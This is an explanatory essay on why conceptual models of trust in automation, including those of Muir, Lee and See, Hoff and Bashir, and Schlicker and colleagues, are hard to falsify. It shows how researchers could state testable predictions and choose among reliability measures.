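# Why conceptual models of trust in automation are hard to test

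## What conceptual models of trust in automation say

Automation is technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process on a person's behalf. Examples include autopilots, pump controllers in dairies, collision alerts for air traffic controllers and car navigation systems. People rely too much on some of these systems and too little on others. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tried to explain both mistakes by how much people trust the machine.

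Most explanations of trust in automation are conceptual models, which describe in words or diagrams how factors influence each other. In a diagram, one box might represent the machine's performance and another the user's trust, with an arrow between them representing the claim that trust changes when performance does. A conceptual model has no equations and doesn't specify how large the effects are, which makes it easy to read but hard to test.

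Three of these models come up often. Bonnie Muir developed hers at the University of Toronto and published it in 1994. John Lee and Katrina See published theirs in 2004, and Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir published theirs in 2015.

### Why trust comes into it at all

How well a machine works does not fully determine whether people rely on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes people who relied on automation while it was failing, which researchers call misuse. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over while it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. The paper also describes disuse, in which people reject automation that could help them, as operators in some paper mills did with automatic controllers.

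Two experiments that Lee and See cite also show that a machine's reliability alone cannot explain how much people trust it, so the explanation has to include something about the user. In one, when a car navigation aid made errors, drivers in a city they knew lost more trust in it than drivers in a city they did not know. In the other, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that performed exactly as well as they did, because its performance was a copy of their own.

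Lee and See argue that trust guides people when automation is too complex to understand fully and the situation calls for something that no procedure covers. An operator who fully understood a controller and had a procedure for every situation would have little need to trust it. The idea comes from research on organisations, where trust takes the place of supervision once managers can no longer watch everyone. The theory therefore implies that trust should matter much less in stable, well-understood settings.

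Psychologists call a quantity in this position an intervening variable. EUROCONTROL's review *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), written for air traffic management, defines it as an internal state between conditions and behaviour that researchers must infer from what they can observe. Adding trust to a model is useful only if knowing how much people trust a machine predicts their use of it better than knowing only how well it works. Some critics doubt that trust explains anything and call it a folk model.

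Air traffic control is a difficult case for any model of trust. Short-Term Conflict Alert, which warns controllers that two aircraft may come too close, went into service in Britain in 1996 after long trials. According to the EUROCONTROL review, none of the reports on it uses the word "trust". They deal with nuisance alerts, effectiveness and training, and controllers seem to think about whether a tool works, not whether they trust it. Yet controllers came to rely on the alert despite known reliability problems, so the obvious theory, that trust follows reliability, fails here too. The review explains that controllers will trust a tool if they understand its limits and can see its benefits. That may be right, but understanding and benefit already provide most of this explanation, and it is not clear what trust adds.

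### Muir's grid of expectations

Muir drew on two theories that were not about machines. In one, the sociologist Bernard Barber argued in 1983 that trust is a set of expectations. People expect the natural and social order to persist, others to perform their roles with technical competence, and those with a duty of care, such as doctors or trustees, to put other people's interests before their own. Barber called this last expectation fiduciary responsibility.

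The other theory came from research on couples. In 1985, John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna proposed that trust in a partner grows in stages. The first is predictability, a judgement about specific acts, such as whether the partner has phoned when she said she would. The second is dependability, a judgement about the partner's character based on many such acts. The last is faith, which goes beyond the evidence to situations the couple have never faced.

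Muir's model is a table with Barber's expectations as the rows and Rempel's stages as the columns. Jieun Lee (2020) reproduces it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Each cell gives an example of what a person might expect of a machine at that stage of the relationship. In the row for technical competence, for example, a dairy operator at the stage of predictability would expect a feed pump to hold its set flow because it did so in the runs she watched. At the stage of dependability she would regard it as a competent pump, and at the stage of faith she would expect it to cope with a load that nobody has tried.

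The model consists of nine expectations and describes one change over time. As experience builds up, trust should rest first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. This is a fairly bold claim for a model stated in words, because it specifies an order.

The grid leaves a good deal open all the same. It does not fix how many hours or trials take an operator from one column to the next. Nor does it settle how much each expectation contributes, or how much an operator trusts a pump that she finds perfectly predictable and rather badly designed. (Muir and her supervisor Neville Moray later added up six components, as Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) note in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*.)

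Sources disagree about the order in Muir's 1994 model. Lee and See describe it as running from predictability to faith, while Jieun Lee's abstract describes it as running from faith to predictability. The latter matches what Muir and Moray (1996) found when they tested the model in *Trust in automation. Part II*, where faith mattered early and predictability late. Because the model exists only in prose, its order can be reversed from one citation to the next.

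### Lee and See's loop

Lee and See kept the components of Muir's model but dropped their fixed order. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. This attitude rests on information about the automation's performance (what it does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Lee and See argue that these three cover nearly all the bases of trust that earlier writers had proposed, including ability, integrity and benevolence, which Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman named in a 1995 paper on trust within organisations.

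| Basis of trust | Barber | Rempel and colleagues | Mayer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Technical competence | Predictability | Ability |
| Process | Persistence | Dependability | Integrity |
| Purpose | Fiduciary responsibility | Faith | Benevolence |

The correspondences are looser than a table suggests. Lee and See list predictability as a feature of performance, but when they sort the terms of an older study by Jennings, they put it under process. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, follows the second reading and groups predictability with understandability, because users who understand a machine can foresee what it will do. Purpose is also ambiguous. Lee and See acknowledge that a machine has no intentions, so they attribute the benevolence to its designers, but they define purpose as the degree to which people are using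 the automation as its designers intended. A driver can know that the manufacturer meant a lane-keeping system for motorways without believing that the manufacturer has her interests at heart. Anyone who writes a questionnaire item about "predictability" or "purpose" has to decide which meaning to ask about.

Lee and See treat performance, process and purpose as kinds of information rather than stages, so they can explain Muir and Moray's result, which is awkward for a model with fixed stages. Operators who have read a description of a pump but not yet run it know its purpose and nothing about its performance, so they begin with something like faith. In this account, trust depends on whatever information people have. This is more plausible than a fixed sequence, but it rules out less, because almost any order fits if the right information came first.

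The diagram itself is a circle. A person takes in information about the automation and forms beliefs; the beliefs feed trust; trust helps to form an intention to rely on the automation; and the intention leads to reliance, meaning that the person engages the automation or follows it. The automation then does something, a display shows the result, and the person takes in new information. Other factors press on the circle at different points:

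- Reputation, gossip and the look of the interface affect beliefs.
- Culture, organisational structure and a general disposition to trust affect trust.
- Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on affect the intention.
- Lack of time and errors in setting the system up come between the intention and the act.
- Weather or poor maintenance can change what the automation is able to do.

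The return arrow, from reliance back to trust, reflects the fact that people learn about a system by using it. People who distrust a system do not use it, so they learn little about it and their trust has no chance to grow. Lee and See point out that this can turn a small initial difference in trust into a large one. Suppose two operators have the same good automatic controller but differ slightly in their disposition to trust, enough for one to switch it on and the other to stay with manual control. The first sees it work and comes to trust it a great deal. The second never sees it work, and her trust may even decline.

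The strength of the loop should depend on the kind of automation. If a system highlights possible targets on a screen, operators can judge its suggestions without ever acting on them, but they cannot judge an automatic pump controller while it is switched off. Lost trust in the pump controller should therefore be harder to regain. Lee and See offer this as one reason trust did not fully recover in an earlier experiment after the automation improved.

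The diagram also covers whether trust is appropriate. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between trust and the automation's capability. They add resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time or to the whole system in general. They draw good calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, but the axes have no units, so the graph doesn't show how much trust suits a system that is right nine times in ten.

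The same is true of nearly every arrow in the model. One runs, in effect, from reliability to trust. The evidence that Lee and See gathered suggests that trust falls as reliability falls, and falls quickly once reliability drops below some point. That point was 90, 70 or 60 per cent in the studies they cite. A small fault with unpredictable results also reduced trust more than a large constant one. Lee and See conclude that no single level of reliability leads to distrust, and that it depends on the timing of failures, their consequences and what people expected. This is a fair summary of the evidence, but for a new machine it predicts little more than the direction in which trust will change.

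### Hoff and Bashir's layers

By 2013 there were many more experiments to account for. Hoff and Bashir (2015), also titled *Trust in Automation*, reviewed 127 studies in 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013. They asked why trust varies so much, rather than what it does, as Lee and See had, and sorted the sources of variation into three layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, and it varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the difficulty of the task, the workload and the risks, and on the user's mood, expertise and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Some of it forms before use, from the system's reputation or experience with something similar, and some changes during use as the person watches the system perform. Design features such as appearance, ease of use and transparency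 influence how people perceive that performance. As in Lee and See's diagram, trust affects reliance, and the performance the user then observes affects trust. Dotted arrows mark the factors that can change within a single interaction.

The model's only indication of timing is its dotted arrows, which separate what can change during a session from what cannot. It doesn't specify how fast those changes happen, how much each layer contributes, or how to combine the contributions. If a person with a trusting disposition has had three bad experiences with a system, the diagram has a place for both facts but doesn't predict how much that person will trust the system.

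The two diagrams disagree about the role of self-confidence, and the disagreement would be worth testing. In Lee and See's diagram, self-confidence acts alongside trust on the intention to rely. In Hoff and Bashir's, it is one of the sources of situational trust. Suppose a trainer makes operators more confident in their own manual control without changing the automation. If Lee and See are right, the operators should rely on the automation less but trust it as much as before. If Hoff and Bashir are right, trust may also change. A 1994 study by Lee and Moray provides some evidence for Lee and See's arrangement, since it found that ratings of trust in a controller were independent of self-confidence, but it covered only one simulated plant.

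Hoff and Bashir's review included studies that measured trust "or a trust-related behavior". Some of the findings behind their model of trust may therefore describe what people did with a machine, with trust only assumed to be the reason. This is reasonable for a broad review, but those studies are a poor basis for testing whether trust causes reliance, because they use a single measurement for both.

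Reliability and reliance may not remain central to conceptual models of trust in automation. *Trusting Automation: Designing for Responsivity and Resilience*, a later article, proposes a model built on situation, semiotics, strategy and sequence. It argues that a system's responsiveness to people and its handling of conflicting goals may now matter more to designers.

### An attitude or a willingness

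Researchers do not agree on what trust is, although all of this assumes some agreement. In 2019, Sheridan, who had been writing about trust in automation since the 1970s, found no agreed definition. The disagreement that matters most for testing is whether trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, or, as Mayer and colleagues define it, the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" who is expected to do something important, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other.

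Lee and See defined trust as an attitude because of a framework they borrowed from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Willingness is an intention, and by the time a person forms one, workload and self-confidence have already influenced it. A researcher who calls the intention "trust" can no longer separate trust from these other influences.

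In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) try to reconcile the view of trust as an attitude with the view of trust as an intention. You might sincerely say that you trust your car's navigation system, yet stay on your usual road in rush hour. What you say expresses an attitude, while what you do expresses an intention. They propose calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and reserving "trust" for the intention, which forms when a person weighs perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk.

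Wisniewski and colleagues' account depends on rewording a passage they quote from Mayer and colleagues. In the original, the comparison of trust with perceived risk determines whether a person takes the risk. Wisniewski and colleagues insert "perceived trustworthiness" in square brackets after "trust", so that risk comes in before trust has formed instead of afterwards.

An experimenter's definition of trust changes how she describes the same events. Suppose a driver follows her navigation system's detour on Monday. On Tuesday she has a flight to catch. Her opinion of the system hasn't changed, but she takes the road she knows. Under Lee and See's definition, her trust is the same on both days, and perceived risk has changed her intention to follow the system. Under Wisniewski and colleagues' definition, she trusted the system on Monday but not on Tuesday. If an experimenter raises the stakes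 and people follow the system less, whether their trust fell depends on which definition she uses.

Sheridan defines trust as a propensity to accept vulnerability and use the automation anyway, "as measured by" what people say or write about their intentions, or by what they do. Because the measurement is part of the definition, nobody could ask whether it works.

### From a model to an observation

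The driver's trust in her navigation system is a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can observe directly. To study it, a researcher needs an operationalisation, a rule for measuring it in a particular study. The researcher might ask her to rate how much she trusts the system from 1 to 7, or record the share of suggested detours that she takes. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021) sorts operationalisations into self-report, behavioural and physiological measures. Even within self-report, Jian and colleagues found that researchers had based their questionnaires on different theoretical notions of trust, so two studies can both report "trust" but have asked about different things.

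Every such rule depends on auxiliary assumptions, which are not part of the model. The detours a driver takes show trust only if she noticed the suggestions, was free to follow them, and was not turning off the road for petrol. Her rating shows trust only if she understands the question as the researcher does.

A test links the model, a prediction drawn from it, measures for the terms in the prediction, and an observation. Lee and See claim that better performance raises trust and that trust raises reliance. The prediction might be that commuters whose navigation system predicts their arrival time to within two minutes for a month will trust it more, and follow more of its detours, than commuters whose system is regularly off by 15 minutes. A researcher could measure trust with a rating and reliance by the share of suggested detours that commuters follow. The researcher might then find that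 the group with the accurate system gives higher ratings but follows the same share of detours as the other group.

The link from trust to reliance may be wrong, but there are other possible explanations. The commuters' ratings may have reflected politeness towards the researcher, or the commuters may have known their roads too well to want advice. Lee and See's diagram already allows for the latter, since it includes self-confidence as a factor that can outweigh trust. The observation contradicts the model only if the researcher has grounds for ruling out these other explanations.

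## Stating what observation would contradict the model

The commuters who trusted their navigation system more without following it more did not contradict Lee and See's model, because the model allows for this combination. A researcher who wants to be able to contradict a model has to decide before running the study which result would count against it.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "This pump controller never lets the flow drop below its set value" is falsifiable, because one low reading would contradict it. "Trust affects reliance, along with other things" is not falsifiable as stated, because no particular observation would contradict it. The first step in testing a conceptual model is therefore to write down an observation that could not occur if the model were true.

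### Four kinds of operator

A researcher could study dairy operators who can leave a feed pump to an automatic controller or run it by hand. She would ask each operator how much he trusts the controller, then record how much of the next shift he leaves it on. Classifying trust and reliance as high or low gives four kinds of operator. If trust guides reliance, as Lee and See hold, most operators should be high on both or low on both. But anyone defending the model can also explain operators who are high on one and low on the other.

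| | High reliance | Low reliance |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | She trusts the controller, so she uses it. | She trusts it, but she trusts her own hands more, or a spoiled batch would cost too much. |
| Low trust | She does not trust it, but she has three other pumps to watch. | She does not trust it, so she runs the pump herself. |

Every explanation in the table uses a factor from Lee and See's own diagram, and any of them may be true of a particular operator. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) explains the mismatches in much the same way. People who trust a system may still do the task themselves when the risks are high, and people may follow a system they do not trust because they are short of time or because everyone else follows it. But if a researcher picks the explanation after seeing the results, she could have explained any operator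 in any of the four cells, so the results are not evidence for or against the model.

Each factor can also either increase or decrease reliance, which makes the model even harder to contradict. A busy operator may hand the pump over to the controller to save effort, or leave the controller off because she has no time to set it up. An operator who worries about spoiling a batch may run the pump herself, or hand it over because she fears her own mistakes more than the controller's. Either workload or risk alone can therefore explain both kinds of mismatch.

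Researchers also have some freedom in where they draw the line between high and low reliance. Lee and See acknowledge that treating reliance as on or off is a simplification, since people often rely on automation to some degree. An operator who leaves the controller on for 55 per cent of her shift could be classified as either high or low reliance, so a researcher who draws the line after seeing the data can choose the classification that fits the model.

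### Getting a forbidden result back

The researcher can repair this by committing herself in advance to the direction of each effect and the conditions in which she expects it. She might write: "Among operators who have only one pump to watch, who lose nothing if a batch spoils, and who are equally confident in their manual control, those with higher trust will leave the controller on for longer." The model, in this sharper form, forbids a result in which the operators with higher trust leave it on no longer than the rest. If that happens, she cannot blame workload, because she kept it low, and she cannot blame risk or self-confidence either. (The prediction concerns group averages, since any one operator may knock a switch.)

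Specifying only the direction of each effect rules out much less. Suppose that reliance rises with trust and workload and falls with self-confidence and perceived risk, but nobody knows how strong each effect is. The model then predicts which of two operators will rely more on the automation only when all four factors favour the same operator. If one operator has more trust but also more self-confidence, either could rely more. When the four factors vary independently, they all favour the same operator in one pair out of eight. With ten factors, which is fewer than Hoff and Bashir include, they do so in one pair out of 512. Adding a box to a diagram therefore usually makes the model rule out less, unless somebody also specifies the size of the new effect, even though the diagram looks more complete.

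In Lee and See's theory, trust guides reliance when automation is too complex to understand fully. A researcher can test this by measuring how well operators understand the pump's controller before the experiment. The link between trust and reliance should be weaker among operators who can say what the controller will do in every situation. A link just as strong among them as among the other operators would count against the theory. Without the earlier measurement, the researcher could excuse a failed prediction by deciding afterwards that the operators understood the pump too well.

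### The folk-model dispute

Some critics think the problem is more basic than careless predictions. Dekker and Hollnagel argue in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that the field of human factors is prone to folk models, everyday ideas about the mind that researchers treat as scientific explanations. Their main example is complacency, which roughly means that people stop watching automation closely because it seems to work.

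Suppose a crew misses a wrong altitude reading, and an investigator concludes that they were complacent. If her only evidence is the missed reading, "complacency" is just another name for the miss and does not explain it. Dekker and Hollnagel argue that folk models substitute one label for another in this way, when researchers should break a large construct into specific things they can measure. They also argue that folk models cannot be falsified. The investigator would call a crew complacent if it missed the reading and not complacent if it caught it, so no crew could prove her wrong. Finally, they argue that people easily apply folk models to situations the models were never meant for. They propose that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of people's performance.

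Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) reject the charge that trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them) are unfalsifiable. They point to a large body of experiments on all three constructs. They also argue that researchers can measure these constructs through behaviour, physiology and self-report, and that none of them is just another name for performance.

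Much of this disagreement comes from using "trust" for a construct, a framework and a hypothesis at once. A construct, such as temperature or trust, is neither true nor false, so researchers can only ask whether it is measurable and useful. A framework, such as Lee and See's loop, is a set of constructs that deserve attention and the proposed links between them. It can be unhelpful or incomplete, but hardly any observation can contradict it until someone specifies how strong the links are and when they hold. A hypothesis, such as the prediction about operators with one pump to watch, can turn out to be false.

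So Parasuraman and colleagues' argument establishes less than they want. If trust is measurable and distinct from performance, the construct is usable, but that doesn't make a model of trust testable. The researcher with the four kinds of operator had measured both trust and reliance, and the model still fitted whatever she found. A larger literature doesn't help if it only adds results that could not have contradicted the model.

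Better evidence that claims about trust can be tested would be a hypothesis that failed and that researchers then gave up. The fixed order of stages in Muir's model, as Lee and See read it, is at least one candidate. It was specific enough for Muir and Moray's experiment to contradict it, and Lee and See dropped it.

The charge of relabelling is harder to dismiss, but it concerns how researchers use a construct. Suppose the investigator had recorded how often each crew looked at the raw altitude data in the half-hour before the fault. Those records could then contradict the claim that crews that check less often miss more faults. Similarly, a researcher who asks operators about their trust before they touch the controller has evidence of trust that does not depend on what they do next. Both examples break a construct down into measurable specifics, as Dekker and Hollnagel ask. They could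 still fairly ask whether the word "complacency" adds anything to the checking rate, or "trust" to the reliability of the machine.

Their own remedy also has difficulties, because although performance is easier to observe than trust, judging it still requires a standard. Chiou notes that people generally use "automation failure" to mean that a system fell short of a widely accepted expectation. Someone has to decide who sets that expectation, who checks it, and whether "the system" includes the people and the organisation around the machine.

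### When a prediction fails

Like the prediction about the commuters, the prediction about operators with one pump depends on auxiliary assumptions: that the questionnaire measures trust, that the operators were free to switch the controller off, and that the log recorded the switching correctly. If the prediction fails, the researcher can keep the hypothesis and conclude instead that the questionnaire does not measure trust.

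Schlicker and colleagues point out that the widely used questionnaire by Jian and colleagues measures more than trust. "The system has integrity" is about whether the system deserves trust, "I can trust the system" is about trust itself, and "I am familiar with the system" is about neither, since a person can trust a system she has never seen. Suppose a researcher averages twelve such items, each rated from 1 to 7, before and after a week in which the controller keeps failing. Over the week, the operators' familiarity ratings rise from 2 to 6. That one item lifts the average by a third of a point, enough to hide a real fall of about the same size in the others.

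But the same move can protect any hypothesis from any result. Karl Popper, whom Dekker and Hollnagel cite, held that such a rescue is acceptable only if it makes the theory more testable. Suppose a researcher says that the commuters in the navigation example ignored the detours because they knew their roads too well. This implies that among people who have just moved to the city, those who trust the system more should follow more detours. If they don't, she can no longer explain the commuters' behavior this way. A researcher who says only that something else must have been on the commuters' minds adds no prediction to test.

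Assumptions are easier to check before the experiment. A pilot study can show whether the questionnaire detects an undisputed change in trust, such as one that follows a dramatic failure of the automation. If it does, the questionnaire is a much less convincing explanation for a later result that contradicts the model.

### A model built by counting links

In *Psychological constructs in driving automation*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2016) set out to build a model of drivers in automated cars that others could test. They began with a model that Stanton and Young had published in 2000, which linked eight constructs, including trust, but didn't show which were causes or whether an effect was positive or negative. Heikoop and colleagues took the direction and sign of each effect from the literature. They searched Google Scholar for every pair of 15 constructs and, among articles with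 at least ten citations, found 43 that mentioned a link between two of the constructs. Then they counted how many articles reported each link and with which sign. Nine constructs had enough links to enter the model, but complacency did not.

The signs on the arrows make the model easier to test. The arrow from task demands to fatigue, for example, is negative, so drivers with less to do should become more tired. A simulator study in which they became less tired would contradict the model.

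Other arrows rule out few results. The one from mental workload to stress is U-shaped, because too little work and too much both cause stress, but the model doesn't specify where the bottom of the U lies. In an experiment with two levels of workload, stress can therefore rise, fall or stay the same. Only an experiment with at least three levels can contradict the arrow, by finding the most stress at a middle level. A note on the diagram says that a driver's mental model, her understanding of how the car behaves, can "recalibrate" trust over time, which could mean a rise or a fall. The articles disagreed about whether feedback from the car has positive or negative effects, and Heikoop and colleagues suggest that this depends on whether the feedback was proper or improper. Unless someone decides beforehand which feedback is improper, that distinction can be used to excuse a contrary result,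 like workload in the case of the dairy operators.

The vocabulary also makes these models harder to contradict. Heikoop and colleagues warn about construct proliferation, in which researchers treat several names for one thing as several things, and they merged many terms to address it. Their entry for mental workload includes working memory, decision making and listening to the radio. Their entry for complacency includes "reliance" and "overtrust". Merging terms simplifies a diagram, but a researcher who can choose among such different measures after a prediction fails will probably find one that fits.

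Almost no observation about trust would contradict the model. Each link its developers counted from trust to another construct came from a single article. They also left out behaviour, performance and accidents, so the model doesn't include reliance and is compatible with all four kinds of operator. They suggest that others could extend it to predict these outcomes.

Another problem is that Heikoop and colleagues counted an article even if it only cited an earlier one for a link, so a single experiment with many citations could count several times. Thirteen articles reported that mental workload increases attention, and one reported the opposite. If a careful new experiment also found the opposite, the score would be thirteen to two and the arrow would not change. Counting articles is a good way to find out what researchers believe, but it treats a contrary result as a minority opinion. Heikoop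 and colleagues acknowledge that consensus does not imply truth and that researchers may favour constructs that are easy to measure. They propose testing the arrows in driving simulators, with questionnaires, eye trackers and heart-rate monitors.

In Heikoop and colleagues' model, workload increases attention, and attention helps to establish situation awareness. Taken literally, this means that busier people should be more aware of what is going on. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, whose awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose. This does not refute the model, because Heikoop and colleagues had limited it to driving and advised caution about applying it to fields such as aviation. That defence is legitimate because they set the limit years before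 the result. A driving study could run a similar test, and the same result there would be much harder to reconcile with the model.

### The Trustworthiness Assessment Model

Schlicker and colleagues' own model, the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, describes how people judge whether an AI system deserves their trust, an earlier step than the one Lee and See's model covers. People can't observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues such as published accuracy figures, explanations, certificates or a company's logo. How closely this perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness depends on whether relevant cues are available, and on whether people notice them and give them the right weight.

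Actual trustworthiness in this model depends on a person's standards. A novice who would do worse alone may reasonably trust a diagnostic system that is right 85 per cent of the time, while an expert may require 95 per cent. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time is then trustworthy for the novice but not for the expert. If a researcher asks about standards only after people have rated the system, she can nearly always find standards that make their ratings correct. She can test the model by asking before they rate it. It would then be contradicted if the expert accepted the system and the novice rejected it, provided that both believed the 90 per cent figure and cared only about accuracy.

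Schlicker and colleagues explain how perception leads to behaviour by picturing perceived trustworthiness as a circle. One part represents signs that the system meets the person's standards, another represents signs that it does not, and the rest represents uncertainty. The person trusts the system when the favourable part passes a trust threshold, which depends on her disposition. She acts on her trust when it passes a behaviour threshold, which depends on the stakes. Both thresholds can move, and the model includes no method for locating them, so a high behaviour threshold can always explain why someone trusts a system but doesn't use it. When someone uses a system without trusting it, Schlicker and colleagues hold that her behaviour only resembles trusting behaviour and comes from time pressure or conformity. This model therefore also fits all four kinds of operator.

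Researchers can test the thresholds without locating them. Under the model, a person who follows the system when a mistake would cost her £100 should also follow it when a mistake would cost £10, given the same evidence and the same possible gain. People who regularly followed it at £100 but not at £10 would contradict the model, wherever their thresholds were.

The claims about cues need a different design. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes changing the real quality that a cue is supposed to reflect and measuring whether people's judgements change with it. A researcher could build two versions of a program that classifies skin lesions, one 95 per cent accurate and one 80 per cent, and have each display its accuracy. If people rated both versions the same, a defender of the Trustworthiness Assessment Model could reply that they had overlooked the figure or given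 it the wrong weight. An eye tracker or a memory question can check whether they saw it. The weight is harder to check, because the researcher infers it from the same ratings she wants to explain. She can avoid this circularity by estimating each person's weights from one set of systems and using them to predict that person's ratings of another set. But she would have to supply her own formula for combining the cues, since Schlicker and colleagues don't specify one and expect it to be nonlinear and to depend on the order of the cues. If her predictions failed, the error could be in her formula rather than in the model.

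An experiment with labels shows why it matters to write the prediction down first. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, found that people evaluated unlabelled AI products much like products labelled as having intermediate trustworthiness. In Schlicker and colleagues' model, a missing cue leaves uncertainty, and only favourable signs count towards the thresholds. One fair reading of the model is that unlabelled products would do worse, which Pfeuffer's result contradicts. But it is also fair to treat a missing label as a cue in itself, and the result is consistent with that reading.

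Two papers use the model as a framework. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues examined how people judged medical agents based on large language models. The judgements differed a good deal, which the study attributes to differences in people's standards, how they weighed risks and benefits, and how they found and used cues. It concludes that the findings underscore the model's utility. But the model would also have explained agreement, as the result of shared standards and cues. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares how students and employees see their university's chatbot and ChatGPT, extends the model's logic from trust to perceived privacy, hallucinations and sustainable use, and notes that it does not test these mechanisms experimentally. This is close to what Dekker and Hollnagel meant by overgeneralisation, since the extension came in the same year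 that Schlicker and colleagues wrote that every concept in the model still required empirical evaluation.

Schlicker and colleagues do make one claim that is nearly ready to test. People often judge a system by what others, such as certification bodies, say about it, and the claim is that these judgements may be more accurate when those others make their own standards explicit. A researcher could show half the participants a certificate and the other half the same certificate with a list of the standards behind it. She could score each judgement as right or wrong if she had recorded every participant's own standards beforehand and knew whether the system met them. Finding that the list made no difference to accuracy would contradict the claim.

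### Trust as a relationship

John Lee's 2004 model with See emphasised calibrating trust, but in *Trusting Automation* (2021) he and Erin Chiou argue that designers should support a process of trusting in which people and automation can influence each other, rather than try to maximise or calibrate trust. *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, by Chiou and Jessica Lee, explains that the older picture of a high-performing machine doing a well-defined task under a human supervisor no longer fits more capable and interactive AI systems.

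The relational account offers situation, semiotics, strategy and sequence as headings for research. No observation could contradict a heading, so each needs a hypothesis. Sequence is the easiest to turn into one. If the history of an interaction matters, people who see ten successes and three failures should end up with different levels of trust depending on the order. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that errors weigh more heavily at the start of an interaction, so the hypothesis can predict that early failures will reduce trust more than late ones. Finding that three late failures reduced trust as much as three early ones would contradict it.

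*Toward Interactional Trust for Humans and Automation* suggests a way to identify situations that require trust. It draws on interdependence theory, which uses the structure of an interaction's possible outcomes to determine whether the interaction requires trust. Suppose that a dispatcher can accept a delivery plan from a computer program or make her own. The program's plan gains her 10 points if it respects her deadlines and loses her 5 if it doesn't, while her own plan always gains 2. She should accept the program's plan only if she thinks the chance that it respects her deadlines is better than about 47 per cent, so her choice depends on what she expects of the program. Now suppose that her own plan always gains 12. She should use it whatever she thinks of the program. Trust should therefore predict dispatchers' choices in the first situation but not in the second. If an experiment found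 that trust predicted their choices equally well in both, that would be evidence against the account.

The account's central claim is harder to test, because Chiou and John Lee say only that responsivity may now matter more to designers than reliability does, and no result could contradict that. An experimenter could test a stronger version by comparing two planning programs on days when a road closure disrupts the schedule. One program is right 85 per cent of the time and offers a revised plan within a minute whenever a dispatcher objects, while the other is right 95 per cent of the time but never revises its plans. The hypothesis would be that dispatchers using the first program get back on schedule sooner. The experimenter has to define responsivity by what the program does. If she calls a program responsive whenever dispatchers work well with it, "responsivity" becomes another name for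 success, as "complacency" was for the missed reading. She also needs a defensible way to arrive at the 85 and 95 per cent figures.

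## Measuring how reliable the automation is

To report that a planning program is right 85 per cent of the time, an experimenter has to decide what counts as right, which cases to count and what total to divide by. Different choices can change the figure for the same program by 40 percentage points or more, so the predictions of the claim that "trust follows reliability" depend on which figure she uses.

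### One aid and five figures

Suppose an automated aid inspects 200 items in a factory, 20 of which are defective. It flags 18 of the defective items and 18 of the 180 good ones.

| | Defective | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 162 | 164 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The aid classifies 180 of the 200 items correctly, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. But only 18 of its 36 alarms are right (50 per cent), compared with 162 of its 164 silences (98.8 per cent). Statisticians call these two shares predictive values. The columns also give the hit rate, which is the share of defective items that the aid flags, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of good items that it passes. Both are 90 per cent here.

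Accuracy can be misleading on its own. If 20 of 200 items should be flagged, an aid with a dead sensor that never flags anything is still right about the other 180, which makes it 90 per cent accurate.

Users experience different reliability figures depending on what they find out afterwards. An inspector who opens every flagged item and ships the rest will find that the machine is right about half the items it flags. She won't learn about the two defective items it missed unless a customer returns them, so in her experience it is right half the time. A laboratory participant who sees the correct answer after every item will find that it is right 90 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone at work experiences the hit rate, because they would have to know about every defective item, including those nobody caught.

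The predictive values also depend on the base rate, the share of items that are defective. Suppose the factory improves until only 20 items in every 2,000 are defective. The aid still flags 90 per cent of defective items and passes 90 per cent of good ones. But it now flags 18 defective items and 198 good ones, so only 8.3 per cent of its alarms are right. Its accuracy is still 90 per cent, and 99.9 per cent of the items it passes are good.

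If the inspectors' trust follows accuracy, it should stay the same. If it follows the share of alarms that are right, it should fall sharply, and if it follows the share of silences that are right, it should rise slightly. The researcher therefore has to choose in advance which of these measures to use.

In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) tested whether it matters which reliability figures people know. Sixty students kept simulated drones level while a detector warned them of possible threats in the drones' images. Each student used one detector with 74 per cent accuracy and another with 90 per cent. Some students learned the detectors' overall accuracy, some the predictive values, and some the hit and correct rejection rates.

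Which figures the students learned made no significant difference to their trust, but it did affect how often they checked the detector. When the less accurate detector stayed silent, students who knew its predictive values did not check 84 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who knew its accuracy and 38 per cent for those who knew its hit and correct rejection rates. Experimenters who tell participants how reliable a machine is should therefore report which figures they gave.

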